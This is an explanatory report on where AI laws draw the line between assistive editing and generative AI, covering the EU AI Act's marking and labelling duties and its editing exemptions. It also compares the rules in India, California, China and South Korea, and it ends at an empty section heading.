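# Drawing the line between assistive and generative AI in safety regulation

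## What is the line between assistive and generative AI, and why do laws draw it?

Assistive AI helps a person with work that remains their own, for example by correcting spelling, removing hiss from a recording or formatting a document. Generative AI produces new text, images, sound or video. Many AI laws exempt assistive AI but place duties on generative AI, such as a duty to mark its output as artificial. Other provisions exempt software that only supports a human decision, but not software that shapes it. However, a single product is often both assistive and generative.

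A journalist can use the same word-processor tool to correct the spelling in a draft, to make a paragraph livelier by changing its tone and the order of its argument, and to generate a whole article from a one-line request. Legislators who want readers to know about machine-written text must decide where in this range duties begin. The European Union draws the line between the first use and the second. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list spellchecking among the exempt edits, and rewriting that changes "style, structure and meaning" among the changes that need a mark. When one system does both kinds of work, its minor edits are still exempt, so the duty depends on the output rather than the product.

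### The EU AI Act in outline

The guidelines interpret the EU AI Act, a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems into four risk categories. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative reading of the Act. Most of the duties discussed here fall on providers and deployers, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. The Act also relies heavily on a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider declares in the instructions, sales material and technical documents, so part of a provider's legal burden depends on what it writes there.

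The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and changed its timetable. As of December 2026, the EU's line for content is in force, but its line for decisions does not yet apply to anyone. Article 50, which contains the marking duty and several other transparency duties, has applied since 2 August 2026, though providers whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or education, start on 2 December 2027, and duties for high-risk AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, have had duties since 2 August 2025, as the law firm Cooley notes.

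### Three places where laws draw the line

For content, the question is whether AI edited something or generated it. The distinction matters to the audience, and the European Commission says the transparency duties are meant to reduce impersonation, deception, misinformation and fraud. Real media rarely fit neatly into either category. In *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, Sekwenz (2026) notes that a single video may contain anything from automatic subtitles and better lighting to an entirely synthetic person. Sekwenz argues that the test should be whether AI materially changes what the content communicates, not merely whether AI was used.

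When AI is used in decisions, the line depends on whether it supported the outcome or shaped it. Here the law protects the job applicant or the borrower, who may never see any AI output. The European Commission's *Article 6* page treats systems for a list of sensitive uses as high-risk, but exempts those that pose no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A similar question arises when software advises a doctor.

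Many companies train someone else's model further on their own data, and legislators have to decide whether such a company has adjusted an existing model or become the developer of a new one. For AI systems, the Commission's transparency guidelines treat a company as the provider of a new system if it modifies an existing generative system, for example with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report on rules for the most capable models, suggests that policymakers may want different obligations for the original developer and for a downstream company that modifies the model.

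A single product can raise all of these questions. Software that summarises job applications for a recruiter produces text, may influence which candidate is chosen, and may run on a model that its supplier has adapted. We can infer little about one question from the answer to another. For example, the recruiter may read only the summaries even if the supplier changed the model only slightly.

The legal line between assistive and generative AI does not follow the technical meaning of "generative". A language model writes by predicting one small piece of text after another. When asked to fix a comma, it will often write out the whole sentence again, so in the technical sense it has generated every word. The Commission's guidelines exempt AI translation, in which every word is new, but require a mark when AI removes a person from a photograph and so changes its meaning, even if most of the picture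 is untouched. A system can also matter without generating prose. For example, a credit-scoring model may produce a single number that decides whether someone gets a loan.

### What sets off a duty

A trigger is the fact that makes a legal duty apply. For the writing tool, the trigger is a property of the output. Legislators can also attach duties to the system or model that produces the output, as the AI Act does in several ways.

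A function-based trigger depends on what a system is used or intended to do. Under Article 6, for example, a text classifier may be high-risk if its provider offers it for grading students, but is not if the provider offers it for sorting product reviews. A capability-based trigger depends on what a system is able to do, whatever its declared use. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model is classed as having "systemic risk", and faces heavier duties, if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. An input-based trigger depends on what went into a system. For example, the same article presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication,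 in the number format that computers use for decimals.

Each kind of trigger has a weakness. An authority can find a system's declared function in its documents, but the provider wrote them. Capability is more closely tied to the danger but harder to establish. *Small models, big threats* (2026) points out that good evaluations demand a lot of expertise and that benchmarks go out of date quickly. Developers also often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives this as the reason governments use computation as a stand-in. A developer can estimate the computation before training starts, if only to set its own budget. But training computation is only a partial stand-in. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the way people run a model also affects what it can do, yet every existing regime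 of this type counts training computation and none attaches a duty to inference, the computation a model uses when it runs.

Legislators can combine triggers so that one catches systems that another misses. The July 2026 amendments ban AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban applies to providers in two cases. The first, based on function, is when the system's intended purpose is to produce such images. The second, based on what the system can readily do, is when its design or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result and it lacks adequate safeguards. A provider that declares an innocent purpose escapes the first condition but may still meet the second.

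Triggers also differ in precision. Some are rules, whose content the legislator fixes before people act, such as the limit of 10^25 operations. Others are standards, whose content authorities and courts settle case by case afterwards, such as the exemption for AI that does not "substantially alter" its input.

### Two ways to get the line wrong

The usual reason for not applying the duties to all AI is that the burden of regulation should be proportionate to its benefit. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the Act as a balancing exercise, in which the legislator leaves minimal-risk systems alone because the burden of regulating them would exceed the benefit. This reasoning requires a boundary, and any boundary will misplace some cases. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* explains that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold splits them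 into two groups using something measurable that only approximates the risk.

One error is to write a law that covers harmless assistance. The most visible harm is the cost of compliance. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models and add up to 17% to development costs. Those are upper bounds that predate the 2026 amendments, and marking the output of a writing tool should cost far less than meeting the full high-risk requirements. If every spellchecked email carried an AI mark, readers would also learn almost nothing from the mark. A wrong label can also hurt the person who posted the content, since platforms may demote or remove it, as Sekwenz warns.

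A law can also make the opposite error and miss consequential changes. Someone may then mistake a fabricated recording for a real one, or a company may reject an applicant based on the output of a system that nobody had to test. These harms are harder to count than compliance costs, and easier to leave out of the argument, because they fall on people outside the firm who may never learn that AI was involved.

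A labelling scheme can put warnings on harmless content and also miss harmful content. Sekwenz reports an earlier study of COVID-19 warning labels on TikTok, in which researchers checked videos by hand. Of those videos, 37.3% were benign but carried a warning, and 7.7% were harmful or misleading but carried none. The labels concerned health information, so these figures can't be used to predict error rates for AI marks.

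The EU has already had to correct the first error, classing too many systems as high-risk. The original Act treated certain "safety components" of products as high-risk, and in July 2026 the EU concluded that the definition was unclear enough to stretch the high-risk class beyond what the risks justified. The amended text excludes AI that serves only non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience or efficiency. On its own, this exclusion would have made the opposite error by leaving out convenience features whose failure could injure someone. The next paragraph of the amended text brings back any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, so classification depends on what happens when the system fails.

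### Gaming the line, breaking the law and changing conduct

Firms respond to where legislators draw the line. Suppose a company sells software that grades school essays, a use that the AI Act treats as high-risk, and the high-risk duties already apply. The company could keep selling the software and ignore the duties. That would be non-compliance, because the law applies and the company breaks it. Or it could remove the grading and leave a tool that only checks whether students have handed in every page. That would be a real change of conduct of the kind the law was meant to produce, because no student's mark would depend on untested software.

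The company could also keep the product as it is and change the description. Yew and colleagues imagine a firm that presents an education product as a general-purpose model with many uses, including schools. The firm keeps the same access to classrooms but faces fewer requirements. This is threshold gaming, which means changing a measured quantity, a design or a description to fall on the less regulated side of a legal threshold while the regulated activity stays the same. Yew and colleagues use an older word, "avoision", for a closely related idea: conduct that follows the letter of a law, defeats its intent and saves money. Their AI cases are hypotheses, and in 2025 they found little documentation of such conduct under the Act. They rely instead on precedents such as a 2001 Chrysler model. Chrysler imported it as a passenger car to avoid a tax, then removed the rear seats so that it counted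 as a light truck under milder environmental requirements.

Compliance is expensive, which pushes firms away from the more heavily regulated side of the line. Open defiance is expensive too, since a breach of Article 50 can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Gaming the line avoids both costs if it works. But if an authority looks past the description and finds that the product was for grading essays all along, the company was in breach, and under a vague standard nobody can be certain beforehand what the authority will find.

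Gaming a threshold and making a real change can look the same from outside. Suppose a developer keeps its next model just under 10^25 training operations. It may have built a weaker model, which reduces the risk the threshold is meant to track. It may have trained the model less and compensated with more computation at the time of use, which the threshold does not count. Or it may have found a more efficient training method for ordinary commercial reasons. Article 51 keeps capability as a separate ground for classification, so a developer below the threshold avoids the presumption but may still have the duties. However, an authority has to test the model to tell which of the three explanations is correct, and the threshold was meant to make that testing unnecessary.

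## When does AI editing become AI generation under EU law?

For content, the AI Act ties the duty to the output, so someone must determine what the software did to each text or picture. Article 50(2) gives most of that work to the provider. Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. The mark may be a watermark hidden in the pixels or signed metadata attached to the file. People usually notice neither, so the provider must also offer a way to detect the mark. Older systems now face the same duty as new ones, as Jarovsky (2026) noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

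The Act makes exceptions for AI that performs an "assistive function for standard editing" and for AI that does not "substantially alter" the deployer's input or its meaning. It defines neither phrase. Most of the detail comes from guidelines that the European Commission issued on 20 July 2026.

### What the marking duty covers

The European Commission distinguishes generating content from manipulating it. A system generates content when it produces new material, such as a song from a written prompt, and manipulates content when it alters existing material, such as a voice recording. Output of both kinds must be marked. To avoid this requirement, the provider of an editing tool has to show that the tool's edits are minor.

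Human work on the same content doesn't remove the duty either. Content that mixes AI output with human-made material still counts as synthetic if the AI part goes beyond standard editing, and the Commission sets no minimum share for that part. For example, if a reporter writes nine paragraphs of an article and has a chatbot write the tenth, the article contains synthetic text.

Some outputs fall outside the marking duty even if none of its exceptions applies. The Commission excludes source code, including comments in ordinary language that form an integral part of it, and short outputs (single words, image captions, button labels, and alt-text, the picture descriptions read aloud by screen readers). It also excludes playlists and rankings of existing content, sensor recordings, messages that pass only between machines, and the intermediate reasoning of AI agents. Strictly technical documents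 that stay inside a company can also go unmarked if only a limited group of professionals will see them and the company has safeguards against leaks.

The Commission's reason is that Article 50(2) exists to help people tell AI content from other content, so it serves no purpose where people aren't meant to read or act on the output. This is a good reason to leave out source code but a poor one to leave out captions, because people read captions, and a false one can change how they understand a photograph more than any retouching could. Cost and practicality better explain the exclusion of short text, since a few words leave little room for a hidden signal.

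### Two exceptions, one test

The European Commission defines standard editing as preparing existing content for publication or distribution without generating new content. Its aims include removing obvious technical or grammatical errors and meeting the usual requirements for layout, formatting or accessibility. An edit no longer counts as standard editing when it materially changes the content, for example by restructuring it, in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent".

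The exception for minor alterations depends on whether the system has significantly manipulated the input or its semantics. The Commission lists the format, type of medium and style as relevant factors, and again asks whether the changes affect meaning, style or intent. It says that each case must be assessed individually, so providers and authorities cannot use a measurement to decide whether the exception applies.

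The exception for standard editing covers only edits that prepare existing content for publication. The exception for minor alterations applies whatever the purpose of the edit and requires only an input to compare the output with. This difference hardly matters in practice, because the Commission uses the same phrase for both exceptions and gives a single list of exempt edits without saying which exception covers which edit.

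For text, the list of changes that don't need a mark includes correcting spelling and grammar, minor stylistic polishing, translation and transcribing conversations. For pictures and sound, it includes removing noise, minor cropping, removing red-eye, blurring faces, deleting backgrounds, adding colour to black-and-white images, and filling in pixels to fit a picture to a new screen shape. The list of changes that need a mark includes summaries, paraphrasing that goes beyond minor polishing, face replacement, altering a person's body shape or skin colour, composite images, realistic speech in a specific person's voice, and removing or inserting objects or people where this changes the meaning.

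The guidelines don't settle whether changes of tone need a mark, though many people use writing tools to make them. Under the definition, an edit is too big for the exception if it affects meaning, style *or* intent. But the example of paraphrasing that needs a mark involves changes to "style, structure *and* meaning". If a tool turns a stiff letter into a friendly one and keeps every fact, request and paragraph in place, the definition suggests that the letter needs a mark, but the example suggests that it doesn't. The definition should probably apply, because polishing is exempt only if it leaves the style alone.

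Some tools both make minor edits and generate new text. Since only the minor edits are exempt from marking, the provider has to sort the outputs, and the Commission gives no method for doing so. Sorting is fairly easy when the tool has separate buttons, because the provider can leave the spellchecker's output unmarked and mark whatever comes from "rewrite". It is harder with a free-text box. A user who types "make this better" may get two corrected commas or a new argument, and the provider has to compare the output with the input to find out which. A cautious provider will probably mark everything that comes from the box.

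### Do the examples fit the test?

The examples changed considerably before the final text. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, released for consultation in May 2026, required a mark for translations, colourised photographs, blurred faces and deleted backgrounds. The final text in July exempted all four. The draft also required a mark for adding any object that was not in the original picture and for turning a grey sky blue, but the final text requires one only where such changes alter the meaning. The Commission added paraphrasing, face replacement and voice synthesis to the list of changes that need a mark. Summaries needed one in both versions.

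The definitions stayed almost word for word the same, including the phrase about meaning, style or intent, but the Commission reached opposite conclusions about the same four edits two months apart. A provider could not have predicted either list from the definitions alone. Classification therefore depends mostly on the examples, and a provider whose product isn't among them has less guidance than the document's length suggests.

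Translation and summary are the hardest pair to reconcile. The case for treating them differently is that a translator tries to carry over everything the author said, while a summariser chooses what to leave out, and that choice can change the message. If an inquiry report clears a minister on nine counts and criticises her on one, a summary that mentions only the criticism misleads even though everything in it is true. A translation of the whole report would include all ten findings.

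Exempting all translations from marking works for good ones. A bad translation can drop a "not" and reverse the meaning, and under the Commission's general test that output would need a mark. But the provider can't know whether a translation contains such a mistake when the system produces it, so a category-wide exemption at least spares providers a check they could not carry out. The Commission also treats summaries as a category, so even faithful ones need a mark. A tool that picks out the three main sentences of a text and reprints them unchanged is hard to classify, because the Commission excludes systems that merely select existing content but wants summaries marked.

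The exemption for translation is also hard to reconcile with the European Commission's wording. The Commission considers an alteration substantial if AI has significantly manipulated the input data *or* its semantics. Translation more or less preserves the semantics but replaces every word of the data, so on a literal reading it is a substantial alteration. It also does not fit easily under standard editing, which excludes new content. The exemption makes sense only if the test is mainly whether the meaning has changed. That is a reasonable reading of a law against deception, but the Commission never says so outright, and a court may not agree.

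Colourisation fits the test less well. A black-and-white photograph doesn't record whether a coat was red or green, so the software has to make the colours up. This hardly matters in a family portrait, but in a picture of a street battle between groups who wore different colours, it could change who appears to be attacking whom. The final list requires a mark for altering a person's skin colour but exempts colourisation unconditionally, even though software that colourises a portrait has to choose a skin colour for everyone in it.

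Deleting a background is exempt, but removing people or objects needs a mark if it changes the meaning. These rules can overlap, because people and objects are often part of the background. When a shop cuts a shoe out of a cluttered photograph and puts it on white, buyers still see what the shoe looks like. The software may do the same thing when a party's press office deletes the empty seats behind a speaker, but that edit hides something viewers would want to know. A sensible reading is that the exemption covers backgrounds that carry no information the viewer would care about. The Commission's discussion of deep fakes supports this reading. The Commission treats the removal of a passer-by as potentially insignificant, but warns that substantial AI editing of background details in journalistic images may affect how people judge their authenticity.

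However, the provider of a general image editor sells the same "remove background" function to both customers, so it cannot know whether a given background belongs to a shoe or a rally. A test based on meaning therefore requires the provider to know something that only the user knows.

### When the public has to see a label

Article 50(4) uses a different test and puts the duty on deployers. They must disclose when they use AI to make a deep fake, or to generate or manipulate text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. A deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because people must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special tools.

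The Act defines a deep fake as a picture, recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles existing people, animals, things, places or events, and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The European Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic but invented person counts, while a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. Content can be a deep fake even if the deployer does not intend to deceive anyone. The test is how it would appear to its foreseeable audience, including children or elderly people if they are likely to see it.

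The provider compares the output with the input to decide whether it needs a mark, but the deployer decides whether it needs a label by considering what an audience would believe. The Commission's examples of deep fakes include a realistic synthetic video of a chief executive congratulating the staff. The video would be a deep fake even if the executive had approved every word, because the performance never took place. A film in which real actors perform in front of an AI-generated prairie is not a deep fake, because the audience doesn't expect the prairie to be real.

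The duty is lighter for deep fakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, which the deployer must still disclose, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The deployer's duties don't cover purely personal use. An example from the European Commission's May draft is a Christmas card with deep fakes of the sender's own household. The sender doesn't have to label it, but the provider of the software must still mark the image. If the same person publicly shares a deep fake of the local mayor to criticise a policy, the use is no longer purely personal and that person must label it.

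The duty to label AI text depends on whether the text is published and what it is about. A newspaper that puts an AI summary of a town council decision on its website is publishing text on a matter of public interest, so it must label the summary unless it can use the exception for human review. This duty does not apply when a chatbot summarises the news for the one person who asked, because nobody has published the summary.

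To use that exception, the deployer must meet two conditions. First, a human must have reviewed the text or an editor must have exercised control over it. Second, a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it. According to the European Commission, the reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance of the text, at minimum by checking the facts. A spelling check, a cursory approval, an automated review or the mere existence of an editorial policy is not enough. The deployer should also publish the identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility.

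The May draft did not include the requirement to check facts. The Commission also added a rule that the exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. Without that rule, a publisher could have had an editor approve a careful draft, let AI rewrite it, and still relied on the exception.

Under the exception, whether a text needs a label depends on what people did after the AI had finished, not on how much the AI wrote. An article written entirely by a model can appear without a label if an editor has checked it properly, while a human article with a few AI-written paragraphs needs one if nobody has checked it. This is defensible if the aim is to have someone answerable for what the public reads. But readers can't infer from a missing label that a person wrote the text. Publishers also have a reason to call a quick look a review, and an outsider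 can't tell from the article which took place.

Deep fakes have no such exception, so a newspaper has to label a manipulated photograph even if a picture editor has examined it closely.

Unless someone reviews it, a machine translation on a news site seems to need a visible label, even if it needs no hidden mark. The Act's exceptions for standard editing and minor alterations apply to the provider's mark, and Article 50(4), which requires the label, has no equivalent. The Commission also lists an AI-supported translation of a human-written article as an example of text that qualifies for the human-review exception, which would be pointless if translations never needed a label. Spellchecking presumably doesn't require one, since nobody would ordinarily say that a spellchecker had manipulated an article, but the Commission doesn't say so.

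### "Generated" and "modified" in the Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, completed in June (Bontcheva, Bechmann et al., 2026), sets out the details of marks and labels. Signing it is voluntary, but the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance. According to the Commission, about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July.

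The Code does not always require labels to distinguish generated from modified content. Where a label can be visible, a signatory must show the letters "AI" in an icon or an equivalent label. The Code encourages signatories to add the word "generated" or "modified" and to say what has changed, for example that AI altered a face, but Bontcheva and colleagues define "encouraged" as purely voluntary. A news site can therefore use the same "AI" label for a wholly synthetic battle scene and a real photograph with one soldier removed. The Code is slightly stricter on audio, where the spoken disclaimer must distinguish generation from manipulation "where appropriate". In the hidden metadata, providers must record that content is AI-generated or manipulated, but specifying the type of operation, such as object removal, is optional.

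Unlike the guidelines, the Code sets a numerical threshold for marking text. Signatories need not watermark text shorter than 200 tokens (word fragments), or around 150 English words, because current methods can't do so with even basic reliability. Plain text on a website or in a chat also can't carry metadata. A short AI-written post may therefore need a mark under the guidelines but get none under the Code. Bontcheva and colleagues expect the threshold to fall as methods improve.

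The EU's official icons include a basic version and versions for fully generated and partially modified content, as eWeek reported in *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels*. Sekwenz argues that these categories help a deployer choose a label once one is required, but don't specify how much AI involvement makes one necessary. Sekwenz's paper appeared in September 2026 but analyses the March draft of the Code, in which the drafters left questions of scope to the Commission's forthcoming guidelines. In that draft, the "generated" icon was for content without human-created elements or human editorial control apart from prompting, and the "modified" icon was for existing content that AI had partly altered. An article that a person and a chatbot write together from scratch fits neither description.

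The July guidelines answer part of this criticism. Sekwenz names beauty filters, AI-generated captions, background extension and face-swapping as borderline cases. The guidelines now require a mark for face-swapping. Short captions fall outside the duty, and extending a picture's background to fit a new format is exempt. Beauty filters remain unclear. The Commission says that cosmetic adjustments may be too minor to create a deep fake, but it requires a mark for altering body shape or skin colour, and many filters both slim a face and lighten it a little. The answers the guidelines do give come from examples, and the general threshold is about as unclear as Sekwenz found it.

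### A photograph and a statement through five edits

Suppose an environmental group in Germany wants to publish a news photograph of a protest over drinking water with its own 300-word statement, and its staff use a commercial AI editor. The editor's supplier is the provider, which has to mark AI output, and the group is the deployer, which has to label it. The group's water specialist checks the facts in each version of the statement through the fourth round of editing and then approves it. The website names the group as responsible for its content.

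| Round | Photograph | Duty | Statement | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lighten it, remove dust spots | None | Correct the spelling | None |
| 2 | Blur the faces of bystanders | None | Translate it into English | None, thanks to the review |
| 3 | Remove a passer-by at the edge | Probably none | Harden the tone and turn a request for water tests into an ultimatum | Mark begins |
| 4 | Remove a line of police officers | Mark and label begin | Summarise it in 80 words | Mark, though the Code requires no watermark |
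| 5 | Crop it slightly for phone screens | Nothing new | Have the AI rework the approved summary | Label begins |

The May draft would have required a mark for both edits in round two, but the final text doesn't require one for either. Without the specialist's review, though, the group might already have to label the translation, because it informs the public about drinking water, which is a matter of public health.

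The rewrite in round three changes what the group is asking for, so it needs a mark under any interpretation. If the tool had only made the wording angrier, the answer would depend on whether a change of style alone is enough. The statement is roughly 400 tokens, which is long enough to watermark. In the photograph, removing the passer-by matters only if the viewer would have learned something from seeing them. If the passer-by was the mayor, the mark and probably the label would be required from this edit on.

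Removing the police in round four changes what appears to have happened at the protest. The result resembles a real event and would look authentic, so it is almost certainly a deep fake, and the specialist's approval doesn't change that. In principle, the summary also needs a mark. But its 80 words come to little more than 100 tokens, so a provider that follows the Code can leave it unmarked on the web page. If the group exported it in a document format that supports metadata, the Code would require a signed entry in the metadata.

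If the AI changes the substance of the summary in round five, after the specialist has signed off, the review exception no longer applies, and the group must label the text or have someone review it again. A slight crop would be exempt by itself, but the group must keep its label on the photograph because the police are still missing from it. If the AI company has signed the Code, its software must also keep the metadata from round four as far as technically feasible.

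## How do India, China, South Korea and California word the same exemption?

The EU exempts an AI edit from marking if it does not materially affect the meaning, style or intent of the content. India has a similar test based on meaning, while California uses a fixed list of exempt edits. China's test is whether a service can significantly change content. South Korea's main AI law has no express exemption for editing, so whether an edit is covered depends on whether AI "generated" the output. All four regimes outside the EU have taken effect, although South Korea is mostly not imposing fines yet.

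The Indian and Californian labelling rules cover pictures, sound and video but not text, so they don't apply to a writing tool that only makes a stiff letter friendlier. The Chinese and South Korean rules also cover text.

### India: good faith and meaning

India regulates synthetic content through its IT Rules, which bind online intermediaries such as social media platforms. The 2026 amendments came into force on 20 February. According to Fox Mandal's *AI Content MeitY Notifies Much Anticipated IT Amendment Rules*, they cover audio and visual material created or altered with a computer so that it "appears to be real, authentic or true" and depicts a person or event in a way that people are likely to find indistinguishable from reality. The definition doesn't mention AI, so a convincing forgery made by hand in ordinary photo software can also qualify.

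India's main exemption is for routine or good-faith editing. IndiaLaw's *IT Rules 2026 Corporate Playbook* lists formatting, enhancement, technical correction, colour adjustment, noise reduction, transcription and compression among the exempt activities. But a listed edit is exempt only if it does not materially alter, distort or misrepresent the substance, context or meaning of the original. Suppose a party's press office uses noise reduction to remove booing from a recorded speech. The politician's words are intact, but the edit has probably distorted the context because the recording no longer shows how the audience reacted.

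The exemption covers "routine *or* good-faith" edits, so nobody has to examine the motive behind a routine one. A good motive also can't exempt an edit that materially changes the meaning. Despite its prominence in the text, good faith therefore matters mainly for unusual edits whose effect on meaning is debatable. Software is also least likely to work out what the editor intended in those cases.

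One further exemption covers documents and teaching or research materials with illustrative content, unless the result is a false record. Another covers work done solely to improve accessibility, clarity or translation, unless it alters a material part of the original.

The October 2025 draft was much broader. It covered any information, including text, that someone had created or altered with a computer and that reasonably appeared authentic, and it had no exemption for editing. Read literally, it would have required a label on a holiday photograph with corrected colours. Mondaq's *MeitY Notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* reports that the ministry narrowed the definition after consultation. The ministry also dropped a requirement that the label cover at least 10% of an image or the first 10% of an audio recording.

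Several parties decide whether the exemption applies. A service that lets people make synthetic content must label it. On large social media platforms, the uploader must declare whether a post is synthetic, and the platform must check the declaration by technical means. A platform that knowingly allows unlabelled synthetic content risks losing its legal protection for what users post. If a tool does both assistive and generative work, the exemption applies to individual edits rather than to the whole tool.

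### California: a closed list

California passed its AI Transparency Act (SB 942) in 2024 and later delayed its effective date to 2 August 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), the version that took effect in August applied only to providers of generative systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users. SB 1000 removed that threshold with immediate effect on 30 September, and the law now applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California.

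SB 1000 also introduced the exemption for editing. Providers must, as far as technically feasible, put a hidden mark in images, video and audio that their system has "created or altered, except by minor modification". The text of the act, which the news organisation CalMatters publishes, defines a minor modification as any of eight kinds of edit:

- changes to brightness, contrast or colour
- sharpening
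- saturating
- file resizing
- scaling
- cropping
- file format conversion
- denoising and removal of background noise in audio

The test depends only on the technique, so the provider doesn't have to consider why the user made the edit or how it changed the meaning. This makes the law easy to apply, but it exempts some edits that can mislead. Cropping can remove the second person from a photograph of a handshake, and a colour change can darken a suspect's skin. Removing the booing from a recording of a speech is probably exempt too, if the booing counts as background noise.

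The list can also leave harmless edits in need of a mark. *SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now*, a critique that The Build published before the act passed, points out that legislators had dropped "resampling" from the list. Resampling changes how many measurements per second a sound file contains, and listeners often can't hear the difference. A provider could argue that it is part of converting a file to another format, but the text is unclear. It is also unclear whether "in audio" limits "denoising" in the last item. If it does, removing grain from a photograph needs a mark.

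In California, as in the EU, the provider of a tool that does both assistive and generative work has to determine which outputs need a mark. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the exclusion as limited to alterations that consist solely of a minor modification, so a picture to which AI has added a person still needs the mark if it is then cropped. The mark must also record whether the system created or altered the content, whereas the EU's Code of Practice lets providers use one category for both.

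An exempt edit can still destroy an existing mark. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) explained to the bill's sponsor in August that Content Credentials, the dominant form of signed metadata, are tied to the exact bytes of a file, so even a slight crop breaks the link. WITNESS found this to be one of the most common ways content loses its record of origin. It asked legislators to require AI tools to issue an updated mark, linked to the old one, after a minor edit. The enacted text requires marks to be permanent or extremely hard to remove, but doesn't include that duty.

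California no longer requires providers to offer users a visible label. SB 1000's author argued that visible labels imply that all unlabeled content is authentic, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026).

Until 2029, the act separately exempts generative systems designed primarily as "assistive technology", which here means products that help people with disabilities. To deter companies from describing an ordinary image generator as an accessibility product, legislators set a penalty of $50,000 for falsely claiming this status, ten times the ordinary penalty of $5,000. Each day counts as a separate violation in both cases. The attorney general and local government lawyers can sue violators.

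### China: what the service can do

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. They cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes "generated and synthesized using artificial intelligence technology", as translated in Sidley's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This definition has no exemption for small edits. The deep synthesis provisions of 2023 determine which edits need a visible label.

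Those provisions created two levels of duty, according to ocpl's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*. Article 16 requires a hidden mark on content that a service has generated *or edited*, whether or not the change is significant. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label where the public is likely to be confused. It lists several kinds of service, including chatbots, voice imitation and face replacement, and adds a general category for those that can generate or significantly change information content. The provisions count image enhancement and restoration as deep synthesis. A small edit may therefore need a hidden mark but no visible label.

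"Significantly" refers to the size of the change, but the provisions don't say how to measure it. Replacing one digit in a photographed price list changes very few pixels but may give readers a very different price. The provisions also require that the public might be confused, so the test depends on the effect on the audience as well as the size of the change, but not on the editor's good faith.

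Article 17 applies to services with certain functions, so it is partly a capability-based trigger. If an app can both remove hiss and imitate voices, a literal reading could require a conspicuous label on everything the app edits. A narrower reading, which applies the duty to each function separately, seems more sensible because hiss removal alone is unlikely to confuse anyone. Providers of services outside Article 17's list must still offer users a way to add a visible label.

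The provider makes the first decision but can pass part of the responsibility to the user. Under Article 9 of the 2025 measures, a user may ask for content without a visible label. The provider can agree if its user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling, and it must keep a record for at least six months. Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) notes that users who publish synthetic content must declare it. Platforms check the metadata and must label a post as suspected synthetic content if they find traces of undeclared AI use. The internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities enforce the rules.

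### South Korea: no exemption for edits

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 31 requires a company to tell users in advance that a product or service runs on generative AI, to indicate when such AI generated an output, and to clearly disclose synthetic sound, images or video that are hard to tell from reality. The article has no list of exempt edits like India's or California's, so a company that wants to leave an edit unlabelled has to argue that its AI did not "generate" the result.

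That argument is easy to make for a filter that only turns down certain frequencies. It is harder to make for a modern noise remover that uses a generative model to rebuild the whole recording, even though the two results may sound the same. Only the rebuilt recording would need a label, and only if "generated" has its technical meaning rather than its everyday one.

The law firm Shin & Kim explains that the duties fall on companies that deliver AI products or services to end users, not on the users themselves. A broadcaster that edits its own programme with someone else's AI tool would normally be a user, so Article 31 would not require it to label the programme. In the EU, the same broadcaster would be a deployer and might have to label it.

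The government issued revised transparency guidelines on 27 January. According to Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*, they allow more flexible labelling for outputs that stay inside a service than for outputs that people download or share. The label can therefore depend on where the content goes as well as on what the AI did to it. For a tool that does both kinds of work, the advance notice applies to the whole product, while the other two duties depend on the output.

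South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT decides whether a company has complied, but it has had little occasion to do so. The US International Trade Administration reports a grace period of at least a year, during which the ministry generally defers investigations and fines except in cases of serious social harm. So companies can't yet learn from enforcement what "generated" means.

### Three edits under the four laws

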